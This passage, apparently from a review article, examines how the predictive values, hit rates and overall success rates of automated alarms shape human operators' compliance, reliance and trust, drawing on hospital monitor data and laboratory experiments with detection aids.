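| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 260 | 531 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm) | 502 | 3,352 | 13% |
| Pause (no beat for 3 seconds) | 272 | 1,963 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 224 | 4,135 | 5% |
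| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm) | 40 | 1,219 | 3% |
| All six | 1,405 | 11,251 | 11% |

The combined PPV of 11% would be a poor guide for a nurse who could see which alarm had sounded, because it averages alarms with very different PPVs, just as the overall success rate averages alerts and silences. Base rates do not fully explain these differences. The ventricular fibrillation alarm was right far more often than the ventricular tachycardia alarm, even though it had fewer true alarms.

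One patient produced 45% of the judged alarms. The heart signal was weak in some of this patient's electrodes, and the monitor failed to count beats that another electrode recorded clearly. Even if all of those alarms were false, leaving them out would raise the combined PPV only to about 20%.

PPV also depends on what counts as an event. One patient accounted for 334 of the 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, and an implanted device stopped each of those episodes. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the duration at which guidelines recommend treatment. A nurse therefore needs one PPV to judge whether the rhythm is abnormal and a different one to judge whether to intervene.

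Earlier counts are broadly similar. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes a study of 2,942 intensive-care alarms, of which 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were significant. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a count of 2,176 alarms in a children's unit, of which 68% were false. Staff had set off another 26% while handling the patient or equipment, and about 5% led to a change in treatment.

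Predictive values can be higher than these. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, programmed monitors in a ten-bed heart surgery unit to sound only when several sensors agreed. The alarm for a fast heart rhythm with low blood pressure had a PPV of about 80%, as did the one for left heart failure (34 of 42 alarms were true). But only 1 of 24 alarms for tamponade, in which fluid compresses the heart, was true. The condition was very rare in the unit, and faulty pressure readings caused many of the false alarms.

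Drew and colleagues judged only the alarms, so their data cannot give a hit rate or an NPV. Calculating either would have required searching the periods without alarms for events that the monitors missed. Bitan and colleagues did count misses, but they relied on busy staff to report them. PPV is usually the easiest of these measures to obtain from a system in service, because each alert identifies a case to examine.

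Aircraft collision warnings can be just as unreliable. The air traffic software, for example, has a PPV of about 20%. People tend to respond less readily to alarms that are usually false, but whether they should depends on the consequences.

### Act, check or ignore

Suppose a cross-check costs C and always reveals the truth. Failing to respond to an event costs M, and responding to a non-event costs F. Correct responses cost nothing extra.

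After silence, an operator who takes no precaution pays M with probability 1 − NPV. Cross-checking is therefore worthwhile if:

(1 − NPV) × M > C

For the 50-case detector, a threat is present in 2 of 26 silences, so the operator should open the photographs during silence only if missing a threat is worse than making 13 checks. The baggage detector misses a threat in 1 of every 1,882 silences. Missing a bomb would surely be worse than searching 1,882 bags, but missing a pocket knife might not be.

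An alert gives the operator three options.

| Response to an alert | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act without checking | (1 − PPV) × F |
| Cross-check | C |
| Ignore | PPV × M |

The operator should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Ignoring is best if PPV is below C/M, acting is best if it is above 1 − C/F, and checking is best in between. If C, the loss from checking, is large enough, this middle range disappears, and the operator should act whenever PPV exceeds F/(F + M).

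Suppose an operator using the 50-case detector loses 1 point for a check, 5 for a false report and 10 for a missed threat. At the original base rate of 30%, the operator would lose an average of 2.3 points by acting on an alert, 5.4 by ignoring it and 1 by checking it, and so should check every alert. At a base rate of 1%, acting would lose 4.9 points and ignoring only 0.3, so the operator should ignore every alert, even though the detector and the penalties are the same.

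A low PPV alone does not justify ignoring alerts. If the penalty for a missed threat were 100 points instead of 10, ignoring an alert with a PPV of 2.7% would lose 2.7 points on average, and checking would again be best. Rare events often have the most serious consequences.

The rule gives the same answer for every alert with the same PPV, so unless something distinguishes one alert from another, the airport officer should check all of them or none. Du and colleagues instead write that, leaving aside the high cost of a missed threat, the officer need manually check only 16 bags out of 100 alerts. But the officer cannot tell which 16 bags contain the threats, and checking 16 at random would find about three of them. Similarly, an NPV of 92% does not mean that an operator should check 8% of silences.

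When checking is not an option, the rule can be written using hit rates. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) considers inspections that look for damage in a structure without harming it. In its example, repairing after a detection is cheaper only if the hit rate is more than 2.11 times the false alarm rate. This threshold depends on the base rate and the costs, so it would be different for another structure.

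Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the same reasoning to a dairy in Israel. An alert there indicates that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Each container produces an average of 4.8 true alerts a day, while faulty sensors cause about one false alert a month across all 30 containers. The PPV is therefore 99.975%. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to look inside costs 750 shekels if the container is empty, because the next production cycle starts late.

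The operator may remember filling the container recently and suspect that the alert is false. Operators estimated that such judgements were right 90% of the time. Even with this suspicion, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 99.8% that the container is empty. Flushing it would cost about 11 shekels on average and checking it about 748, so the operator should always comply with the alert.

The simple rule assumes that a check always reveals whether there is a threat, but an operator may overlook a person in a blurred photograph. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) analyses operators whose own evidence is also uncertain. Such an operator should treat the predictive value as a new base rate and require less evidence after an alert than after silence. With the 50-case detector and the costs above, the operator should report a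 threat after an alert if what they see is at least 0.42 times as likely with a threat as without one. After silence, it would have to be at least six times as likely.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculate that if the operator and the aid each have a d' of 1, the best they can achieve together is a d' of about 1.3. If the aid's d' is only 0.5, the best is 1.08, and an operator who gives that aid too much weight may do worse than they would without it. This may help explain why unreliable aids sometimes harmed performance in the experiments on overall reliability.

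Their results assume that events occur independently over time, that costs do not depend on whether the aid alerted, and that the operator and the aid do not tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if both were looking at the same blurred photograph. The simple rule also treats the cost of a check as constant, whereas leaving the joystick does more harm when the drones are drifting badly. It also requires predictive values that are correct for where the operator is working.

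Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the operator and the organisation bear the same costs, which may not have been true at the dairy. Douer and colleagues described to five employees a case in which an operator had complied with a false alert and ruined a container of milk. The control-room operator thought the action had been mostly correct. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer largely agreed. An operator who expects to be blamed has a personal reason to check alerts that are not worth checking by the factory's own figures.

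## Whether operators trust alerts and silence separately

The best response to an alert depends on PPV, and the best response to silence depends on NPV. Meyer suggested a similar division of operators' trust in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, with compliance and reliance as two possible dimensions. In 2004 he analysed what each should depend on. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) summarise the result in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*: compliance should depend on PPV but not NPV, and reliance on NPV but not PPV.

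Operators may not judge alerts and silence separately. If they apply one general impression of a machine to everything it does, its overall success rate might predict their behaviour well, even though it is a poor guide to what they should do. If they do judge the two separately, an evaluator needs at least two figures to predict their behaviour.

### One kind of trust or two

In single-process theories, every error lowers one general level of trust, which then influences both compliance and reliance. In multiple-process theories, operators trust alerts and silence separately. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) calls these two kinds of trust "trust in signals" and "trust in nonsignals". In the strictest version of multiple-process theories, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

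A single level of trust could explain some results that seem to show two separate processes. For example, false alarms might reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. This could happen with a single level of trust if false alarms damage trust more than misses do and compliance declines only when trust is very low.

If one group of operators complied less than another but relied more, that would be stronger evidence that operators trust alerts and silence separately. If one level of trust controlled both behaviours, and more trust never reduced either, the group that complied less would have to trust the machine less, so it could not also rely on the machine more.

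### The cry-wolf effect

The effect of PPV on compliance is the least disputed part of Meyer's analysis. Getty and colleagues gave people a tracking task and paid them bonuses for tracking accurately and for responding quickly to warnings. Participants responded quickly when PPV was high and usually slowly when it was low. At middle-to-low values, their response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow, so few responses were close to the average.

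The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of operators to respond less to alerts after frequent false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to designers who set thresholds very low to miss as few events as possible. Most alerts are then false, so operators lose trust and respond late or not at all. Their behavior may be reasonable. Getty and colleagues found that their participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the bonuses and penalties on offer.

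The effect also depends on whether operators can check alerts. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes four experiments that simulated the control room of a chemical plant, with PPVs from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check alerts, most either followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%, and nobody ignored that many unless PPV was 50% or lower. When participants could look at further evidence, they ignored far fewer alerts, even if looking took more effort. They began ignoring alerts again when the experimenters made their other task more demanding.

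People do not always adjust to PPV so well. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, participants partly adapted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026), participants looked for hazards in road scenes. In the experiment that included false alarms, they did the opposite of Meyer's participants and ignored the more reliable warnings as well as the less reliable ones.

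None of this shows whether false alarms also affect the response to silence.

### Two aids that were each 60% correct

Dixon and colleagues designed their experiment with the tracking task and the hard-to-read gauge to answer that question. They divided 32 students into four groups of eight. One group had no aid, and the other three had aids that said "one" to report a fault. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half the trials contained a fault.

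| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Overall success likelihood | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 56% |

Participants with an imperfect aid knew in advance which kind of error it would make. If the aid was prone to false alarms, they had reason to check its alerts but could safely ignore the gauge while the aid was silent. If it was prone to misses, they could act on an alert immediately but had reason to watch the gauge during silence.

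| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any fault or alert | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Participants' d' for detecting faults | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a fault, all trials | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a fault after a true alert | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

(Dixon and colleagues give the first two tracking errors as 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid. But they also write that the perfect aid may have improved tracking, so they appear to have swapped the two numbers. The table reverses them.)

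The response times after true alerts fit Meyer's analysis. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid, which suggests they were checking the alerts first. Participants with the miss-prone aid responded as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so the misses did not make them hesitate over alerts.

The tracking results do not fit the idea that operators trust alerts and silence separately. Dixon and colleagues expected participants with the miss-prone aid to track poorly during silence. But participants with the false-alarm-prone aid also tracked much worse than those with the perfect aid, even in trials without a fault or an alert. Tracking did not differ significantly between the two imperfect aids. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

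The false-alarm-prone aid also harmed fault detection more. Participants who used it were significantly worse at detecting faults than those with no aid, but participants who used the miss-prone aid were not.

Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is not enough to reject a single-process theory. They also report how often participants' answers agreed with the aid, and these figures suggest something different.

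| Aid's output | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alert | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarm | – | 35% | – |
| Correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Miss | – | – | 5% |

Participants agreed with correct silences about as often when the aid was false-alarm-prone as when it was perfect, so by this measure false alarms did not reduce reliance. Compared with the miss-prone group, the false-alarm-prone group agreed significantly less often with true alerts but significantly more often with correct silences, which is hard to explain if participants had a single level of trust in the aid.

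The two measures could both be right if participants with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the gauge during silence but waited for an alert before reporting a fault. They had good reason to look early because their aid alerted in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and they then had to judge the alert against a gauge that was hard to read. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that these participants took longer to decide after an alert, whereas preparation should have made them faster. Even so, their poor tracking may partly reflect preparation for the next alert rather than distrust of silence.

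### Effects in both directions

In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt (2009) tested four theoretical models. Participants looked for an enemy target in a series of images, and an aid gave a recommendation before each one. Rice and Hunt varied the aid's reliability and the kind of error it made. They found that only a multiple-process theory explained the results.

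Rice also published a related experiment alone that year. People used aids that were 55% to 100% reliable to search aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. All four effects were significant.

These results suggest that operators judge alerts and silence separately, but that each judgement somewhat influences the other. If operators had only one kind of trust, false alarms could not do more damage to compliance while misses did more damage to reliance. The two kinds are not fully independent either, because false alarms also have a smaller effect on reliance, and misses on compliance.

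Unlike Dixon and colleagues, Rice found that misses reduced compliance. The difference may be due to how the aids were designed. Rice's aid indicated explicitly when it had found no weapon, so each miss was a visible wrong answer. The aid in the gauge experiment gave no signal when it detected nothing.

### Changing one predictive value at a time

Each imperfect aid in the gauge experiment made only one kind of error, so either its alerts or its silences were always right. Most real detectors make both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether false alarms would still affect reliance when an aid makes both.

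Sixty students looked at blurred images of nine digits, each shown for two seconds, and decided whether a 3 was among them. Half the images contained a 3. In some blocks of trials, an aid showed a cue before each image, red to indicate a 3 and green to indicate none. The green cue represented silence from the aid, although participants could see it. Participants gained 10 points for each correct answer, lost 10 for each wrong one, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

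Each participant used one of four aids. In one comparison the aids had the same PPV but different NPVs, and in the other they had the same NPV but different PPVs.

| What differed | PPV | NPV | Overall success likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPV | 90% | 75% | 81% | Participants complied |
| NPV | 90% | 95% | 92% | No significant change in compliance |
| PPV | 75% | 90% | 81% | No measurable reliance |
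| PPV | 95% | 90% | 92% | Participants relied |

The overall figures follow from the predictive values and the 50% base rate. Targets occur after true red cues and wrong green cues, so if *s* is the share of red cues:

PPV × *s* + (1 − NPV) × (1 − *s*) = 50%

For the first aid, *s* is about 38%, so weighting its PPV by 38% and its NPV by 62% gives an overall success rate of 81%. The same calculation gives the overall success rates of the other three aids.

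Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance and reliance by comparing each participant's threshold for reporting a target after a cue with the same person's threshold without cues. Someone who complies lowers this threshold after a red cue, and someone who relies on the aid raises it after a green one.

Increasing NPV from 75% to 95% did not significantly change compliance, as Meyer's analysis predicts. PPV did affect reliance, though it should not have. Participants relied on green cues when PPV was 95%, but when it was 75% they behaved as if green cues carried no information, even though these cues were correct nine times out of ten with either aid. After a green cue from either aid, an ideal participant would have reported a target only if the image was at least nine times as likely with a target as without one.

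Overall accuracy alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because it rose from 81% to 92% in both comparisons. If participants had responded only to overall accuracy, compliance should have increased in the first comparison as reliance did in the second.

Misses clearly reduced reliance in Rice's experiment, so trust cannot depend on false alarms alone. But a single level of trust could still explain the results if it depended mainly on false alarms. Raising PPV would then increase trust and therefore reliance, while raising NPV would have little effect on either.

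Each group had only 15 people, so NPV may have had an effect on compliance too small to detect. Participants also gave all four aids too little weight. With the two better aids, they would have achieved a d' of about 3.0 by following the cues and ignoring the images, but they achieved 2.1 in the first aided block and 2.4 in the second.

Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people who see a green cue consider how likely the aid would be to detect a target if there were one. That probability is the hit rate, which was about 92% for the aid with the lower PPV and 89% for the other. Participants relied less on the aid with the lower PPV, even though it found slightly more targets. They may have concluded from its false alarms that it was a poor detector in every respect, although a low threshold can also cause frequent false alarms.

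### When alerts improve and silences get worse

Schuler had 125 students do a drone task like the one Du and colleagues used. Schuler varied the base rate across five groups so that PPV rose as NPV fell, but kept the detector's hit rate at 80% and its correct rejection rate at 60%. The students were not told how reliable the detector was, but they received feedback after each trial.

The last two columns below show how often participants followed alerts or accepted silence without checking in the final 25 of 100 trials.

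| Base rate | Overall success likelihood | PPV | NPV | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 18% | 96% | 6% | 66% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 92% | 18% | 62% |
| 30% | 66% | 46% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| 40% | 68% | 57% | 82% | 53% | 61% |
| 50% | 70% | 67% | 75% | 54% | 40% |

Compliance was nine times as high in the last group as in the first, although overall success differed by only 8 percentage points. Reliance was lower in the last group. If participants had a single level of trust that followed overall accuracy, both compliance and reliance should have been slightly higher in the last group.

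The reliance figures are irregular and much less clear than the compliance results. The middle group checked 66% of silences, far more than its NPV would suggest, perhaps because it happened to include more cautious people. Schuler's statistical tests also appear to treat each participant's four quarters of the experiment as independent observations, which would make the effect of NPV seem more certain than it is.

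### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A false alarm interrupts the operator and is obviously wrong as soon as they check it, while a miss may be noticed late or never. Operators may therefore remember false alarms better and conclude that the whole system is prone to error. The false-alarm-prone aid also interrupted participants nine times as often as the miss-prone one (72 alerts versus 8), which could have disrupted their tracking whatever they thought of the aid.

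Noticeability does not seem to fully explain why false alarms do more harm than misses. McCarley and Rice made the two equally easy to notice in two experiments, using an aid that displayed a text message in every trial, whether or not it had found a target, followed by a second message with feedback. False alarms still led to worse performance and less use of the aid than misses did. The difference shrank when the false alarms appeared as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements, which suggests that how people interpret an error matters as well as how visible it is. The blurred-digit experiment also showed an asymmetry, even though both colours of cue were visible.

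However, Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, did not reproduce a general asymmetry. Their participants screened simulated baggage with an aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses. They reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but neither response times nor accuracy showed that false alarms were generally more harmful. The evidence for an asymmetry is therefore mixed when both kinds of error are equally visible.

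Another explanation is that people are especially afraid of missing an event, so any doubt about the machine, even doubt caused by false alarms, might stop them from relying on its silence. Wiczorek and colleagues proposed this partly because of an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010). According to Schuler, reducing PPV from 90% to 70% in that experiment lowered compliance by about a quarter, while reducing NPV only from 98% to 93% lowered reliance by a similar amount.

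Those figures look more even when expressed as error rates. The share of alerts that were false tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences when an event was present rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to proportional changes in errors, they were about equally sensitive to both.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested the fear of misses more directly. They told some of their 72 participants that the blurred-digit task represented cancer screening with an alarm system, and the others that it represented sorting two kinds of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same in both versions, and participants could give up 2 points to look at an image again.

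| Aid | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm-prone | 60% | 80% |
| Miss-prone | 80% | 60% |

In the cancer version, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid often rechecked both kinds of cue, even though its "no target" cues were as reliable as the balanced aid's. In the tissue version, they rechecked much less. Participants with the balanced aid rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, although the two were equally reliable. A fear of misses would explain both results.

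The evidence is still weak. The two versions differed in the colours and labels of the cues as well as the story, so perceived danger may not have caused the whole difference. The description also had little effect on rechecking with the other two aids, where a fear of misses should also have mattered. The kind of aid did not significantly change how participants divided their rechecks between the two kinds of cue. Wiczorek and Meyer favour fear of misses as the explanation but acknowledge that their experiment does not settle the question.

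False alarms are not always worse than misses for performance, regardless of their effect on trust. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots were more accurate and did better at the other task with the aid that gave more false alarms. That aid also missed fewer events, whereas Dixon and colleagues compared aids that each made only one kind of error. A designer who adjusts a threshold faces a choice more like the one Wickens and Colcombe studied.

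### How the measure affects the answer

In the gauge experiment, the results on reliance differed depending on whether Dixon and colleagues measured tracking or agreement. Each of the common measures can be misleading in a different way.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether the operator's answer matches the aid's | An operator who ignores the aid can still agree with it |
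| Cross-checking | Whether the operator looks at the evidence | It does not show how much weight the aid has afterwards |
| Response threshold | How much evidence the operator requires after each output | It takes many trials to estimate |
| Response time | How quickly the operator responds | A delay can mean checking, doubt or a busy moment |
| Performance on another task | How much attention the operator takes from it | Preparing for an alert can look like distrust of silence |

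Agreement is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose an operator in the gauge experiment could read the gauge perfectly and ignored the aid. They would agree with 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts and all of its silences. With the miss-prone aid, they would agree with all of the alerts and 56% of the silences. False alarms would appear to have reduced compliance, and misses to have reduced reliance, even though the operator used neither aid. Dixon and colleagues partly avoided this problem by calculating agreement separately for the aid's correct and incorrect outputs.

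In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, all of which gave participants at least two tasks, Schuler distinguished agreeing with an aid from following it without checking. The share of alerts that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points for each 10-point increase in PPV, and the share of silences that they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points for each 10-point increase in NPV. These slopes were not significantly different. People also checked less as predictive values rose, and this effect seemed stronger for silence, but the evidence came from only two or three studies and the difference was not quite significant.

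The meta-analysis supports the claim that people comply more when PPV is higher and rely more when NPV is higher. It does not show whether false alarms also reduce reliance, because Schuler compared compliance only with PPV and reliance only with NPV.

Thresholds can show that people use an aid too little even when they often agree with it. In an experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, people with a d' of 1 sorted factory items with an aid whose d' was 2.3. Ideally, their thresholds after the aid's two outputs would have been 3.9 standard deviations apart, but the gap was 2.0. This gap combines compliance and reliance, and separating them requires an unaided threshold like the one Wiczorek and colleagues measured.

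The same team also examined response times and confidence in the blurred-digit experiment. Response times, like thresholds, showed that PPV affected reliance and that NPV did not significantly affect compliance. Participants' confidence ratings showed neither effect, so a study that used only those ratings would have missed the influence of PPV on reliance.

A single trust rating can miss differences in how operators respond to alerts and to silence. Schuler's participants rated their trust in the detector from 1 to 100 after every trial. In the final quarter, average trust was 48 in the group with the lowest base rate and 61 in the group with the highest. The group with the highest base rate followed far more alerts without checking, as its higher trust would suggest, but it accepted fewer silences.

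## Experiments that told operators different reliability figures

Operators can learn an aid's predictive values from experience, but this takes many trials, and they may never discover some of its errors. Designers can instead tell operators how reliable the aid is. Several experiments have tested whether this helps, but most gave operators only one kind of reliability figure. Du and colleagues compared three kinds in the same task.

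### Telling people how many errors an aid makes

In the 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people judged whether each of 200 photographs of military terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from either an automated or a human aid. Half of them then learned how many errors the aid had made in total. According to Du and colleagues, those who learned this rated both kinds of aid more favourably.

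People who think better of an aid do not necessarily use it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes related experiments from 1999. Students saw each photograph for about three quarters of a second and answered before they saw the aid's answer. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the aid had made. All the students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count in ten randomly selected trials, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Of those who learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

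These students had the total number of errors, which was the figure they needed because they made a single choice for all ten trials, whatever the aid had answered in each. PPV and NPV would not have helped them choose. But they also had little to gain from choosing well. If a student had made 40 errors and the aid 20, choosing the aid would have raised the expected number of correct answers from eight to nine, which was worth one more coupon. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

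People behaved differently when the aid answered first. In another experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students knew that their aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate and saw its answer before giving their own. Their error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right. The aid's wrong answers seem to have misled them, unless the aid happened to be wrong on the harder photographs. The pattern was the same at all three levels. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that reliability might have mattered more if students had received information about it throughout the task instead of only near the beginning.

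Disclosing reliability had a clearer benefit in Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. Participants supervised four drones with software that identified targets as enemy or friendly. Du and colleagues report that participants who knew what share of the software's identifications were correct used a more appropriate strategy and performed better.

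Walliser and colleagues start from evidence that people tend to trust a group of machines as a whole, without adjusting their trust to each one. A separate overall figure for each machine could help by showing which one to check most often, but not whether to doubt that machine when it identified an enemy or a friend.

### What "unknown" means on a battlefield

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told participants a predictive value instead. They studied an aid that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. In the real equipment, a device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies, according to *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant's (2009) report for Canada's defence research agency. In the experiment, every target that the aid identified as friendly was friendly. If there was no reply, the aid reported "unknown", and the target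 could be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend without a working transponder.

An overall success rate makes little sense for this aid, because "unknown" is neither right nor wrong unless one treats it as "enemy". The soldier needs to know what proportion of "unknown" targets are hostile, which corresponds to PPV.

Wang and colleagues told half of their participants the PPV. Bryant reports that participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves, and that telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. People who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to use it more, but beliefs about its reliability were not strongly related to use.

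To judge what was "appropriate", the researchers calculated the best threshold for shooting from the share of hostile targets and the payoffs, then compared it with each participant's threshold. Suppose two thirds of "unknown" targets are hostile, the rest friendly, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. A soldier should then shoot if the target's appearance is at least half as likely for an enemy as for a friend. A soldier who requires more evidence than that is giving the aid too little weight.

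Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways to display the same kind of information. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, and showed reliability either together with the identification or separately. Bryant summarises what appears to be the same experiment, describing one display as a graphic that degraded and dimmed as reliability fell. This graphic helped participants distinguish friends from enemies, and the combined display led to more appropriate reliance. The effect of a predictive value therefore depends partly on how it is displayed.

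Other disclosures were less successful. Du and colleagues note that Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found no clear benefit from disclosing what was essentially a hit rate. They also note that displaying the probability of a target did not improve sonar operators' overall performance in a study by Fletcher and colleagues (2017). But the tasks in all these experiments differed so much that the mixed results may not be due to the kind of figure disclosed.

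### Three kinds of figure in one task

Du and colleagues expected the usefulness of a reliability figure to depend on its granularity and its directness. Granularity is the extent to which the figure applies to specific conditions. Directness is the extent to which an operator can act on the figure without estimating or combining anything else.

Predictive values are both granular and direct. Hit and correct rejection rates are just as granular but much less direct. The overall success rate is not granular, but Du and colleagues consider it more direct than hit and correct rejection rates because a higher number is simply a reason to follow the aid more. They predicted that predictive values would help most and that hit and correct rejection rates would help least. However, the overall figure is less direct than it seems because it doesn't describe alerts and silences separately.

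The experiment used the drone task, in which participants steered with a joystick and could switch displays to look for people in photographs. Du and colleagues recruited 61 university students and excluded one who tracked exceptionally badly. Each student received one of the three kinds of figure. To make sure the students understood it, the experimenters had them calculate it from an example until they got the right answer. The figure stayed on the screen as text throughout the experiment.

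Every student completed 50 ten-second trials with each of two detectors, in varying order. The less reliable one was the detector in the 50-case table. The more reliable one had a d' of 3 and produced 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections. A threat was present in 30% of the trials with each detector, but the students did not know this. After each trial, they learned whether their answer about the threat was correct and how many points they had earned. They rated their trust after every five trials.

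| Detector | Figures disclosed | Reliance | Compliance | Trust (0–100) | Total score (0–15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable | Overall 74% | 47% | 32% | 53 | 10.6 |
| Less reliable | PPV 54%, NPV 92% | 84% | 18% | 53 | 11.0 |
| Less reliable | Hit rate 87%, correct rejection rate 69% | 38% | 33% | 59 | 9.9 |
| More reliable | Overall 90% | 80% | 58% | 77 | 12.2 |
| More reliable | PPV 78%, NPV 97% | 91% | 48% | 72 | 12.2 |
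| More reliable | Hit rate 93%, correct rejection rate 89% | 60% | 55% | 70 | 11.4 |

The clearest effect was on reliance. With the less reliable detector, students told the predictive values left 84% of silences unchecked, compared with 47% for students told the overall reliability and 38% for those told the hit and correct rejection rates. With the more reliable detector, the predictive-value group still relied on silence significantly more than the group told the hit and correct rejection rates, but its lead over the overall-reliability group was smaller and not significant.

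The kind of reliability figure students were given had no significant effect on their compliance, trust or threat detection. It did affect their steering, and therefore their total scores. Students given hit and correct rejection rates had lower total scores than both other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other.

This large difference in reliance produced no clear difference in score. With the less reliable detector, students who knew the predictive values left about ten more silences unchecked in 50 trials than students who knew the overall figure. But they also followed about three fewer alerts without checking, so they made only six or seven fewer checks overall. This could not have raised their average score by much, and with only about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of half a point.

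The groups may also have differed in trust despite their equal ratings, because someone who came to trust the detector's silence more and its alerts less might give it the same single rating as before. Du and colleagues suggest that a scale with more than one question might have been more informative, or that students based their trust mainly on the detector's performance, which was the same in every group.

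### Why the groups relied on silence differently

One possible explanation, consistent with the results but not tested in the experiment, is that people apply whatever number they have to the output in front of them. After a silence from the less reliable detector, a student with predictive values would think of 92%, one with the overall figure would think of 74%, and one who confused the correct rejection rate with NPV would think of 69%. Reliance in the three groups followed the same order.

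Compliance fits this explanation less well. Students who knew that the PPV was 54% complied least, as expected. But those who saw a hit rate of 87% complied no more than those who saw an overall figure of 74%, and none of the differences in compliance was significant. The explanation also doesn't account for the results with the more reliable detector, where the correct rejection rate (89%) and the overall figure (90%) were almost identical but reliance was 60% in one group and 80% in the other. Perhaps two figures that were hard to interpret made some students cautious.

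The hit and correct rejection rates were also at a disadvantage because nobody told the students the base rate they needed to interpret them. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future experiments disclose the base rate or give natural frequencies instead of percentages. Their recommendation to avoid presenting hit and correct rejection rates alone is well supported for this task, but a display that included the base rate might do better.

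The experiment also lacked a group that was given no figures. It therefore shows that hit and correct rejection rates led to worse results than the other figures, but not whether they led to worse results than no figures at all.

Both detectors used the same low threshold, which probably made NPV look especially helpful. If the less reliable detector's threshold had been as far above the midpoint as it was below, its NPV would have been about 85% and its overall success rate about 78%. Those figures would have differed by 7 percentage points instead of 18, so students given the overall figure would have had less reason to check silences unnecessarily. PPV would have been about 63%, still below the overall figure but closer to it than with the low threshold.

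Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help even more when threats are rarer, because the detector will then be silent most of the time. This is plausible for a detector with many false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, an operator who knew the less reliable detector's overall success rate of 69% but not its NPV of 99.8% might needlessly check almost every silence. But if false alarms are also rare, the overall success rate will be close to NPV, and disclosing NPV separately will barely change how people respond to silence.

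### Should reliance equal NPV?

Du and colleagues call predictive values the "gold standard of optimal behaviors". In their view, an operator whose detector has an NPV of 92% should check 8% of silences. The predictive-value group came close to this standard with both detectors.

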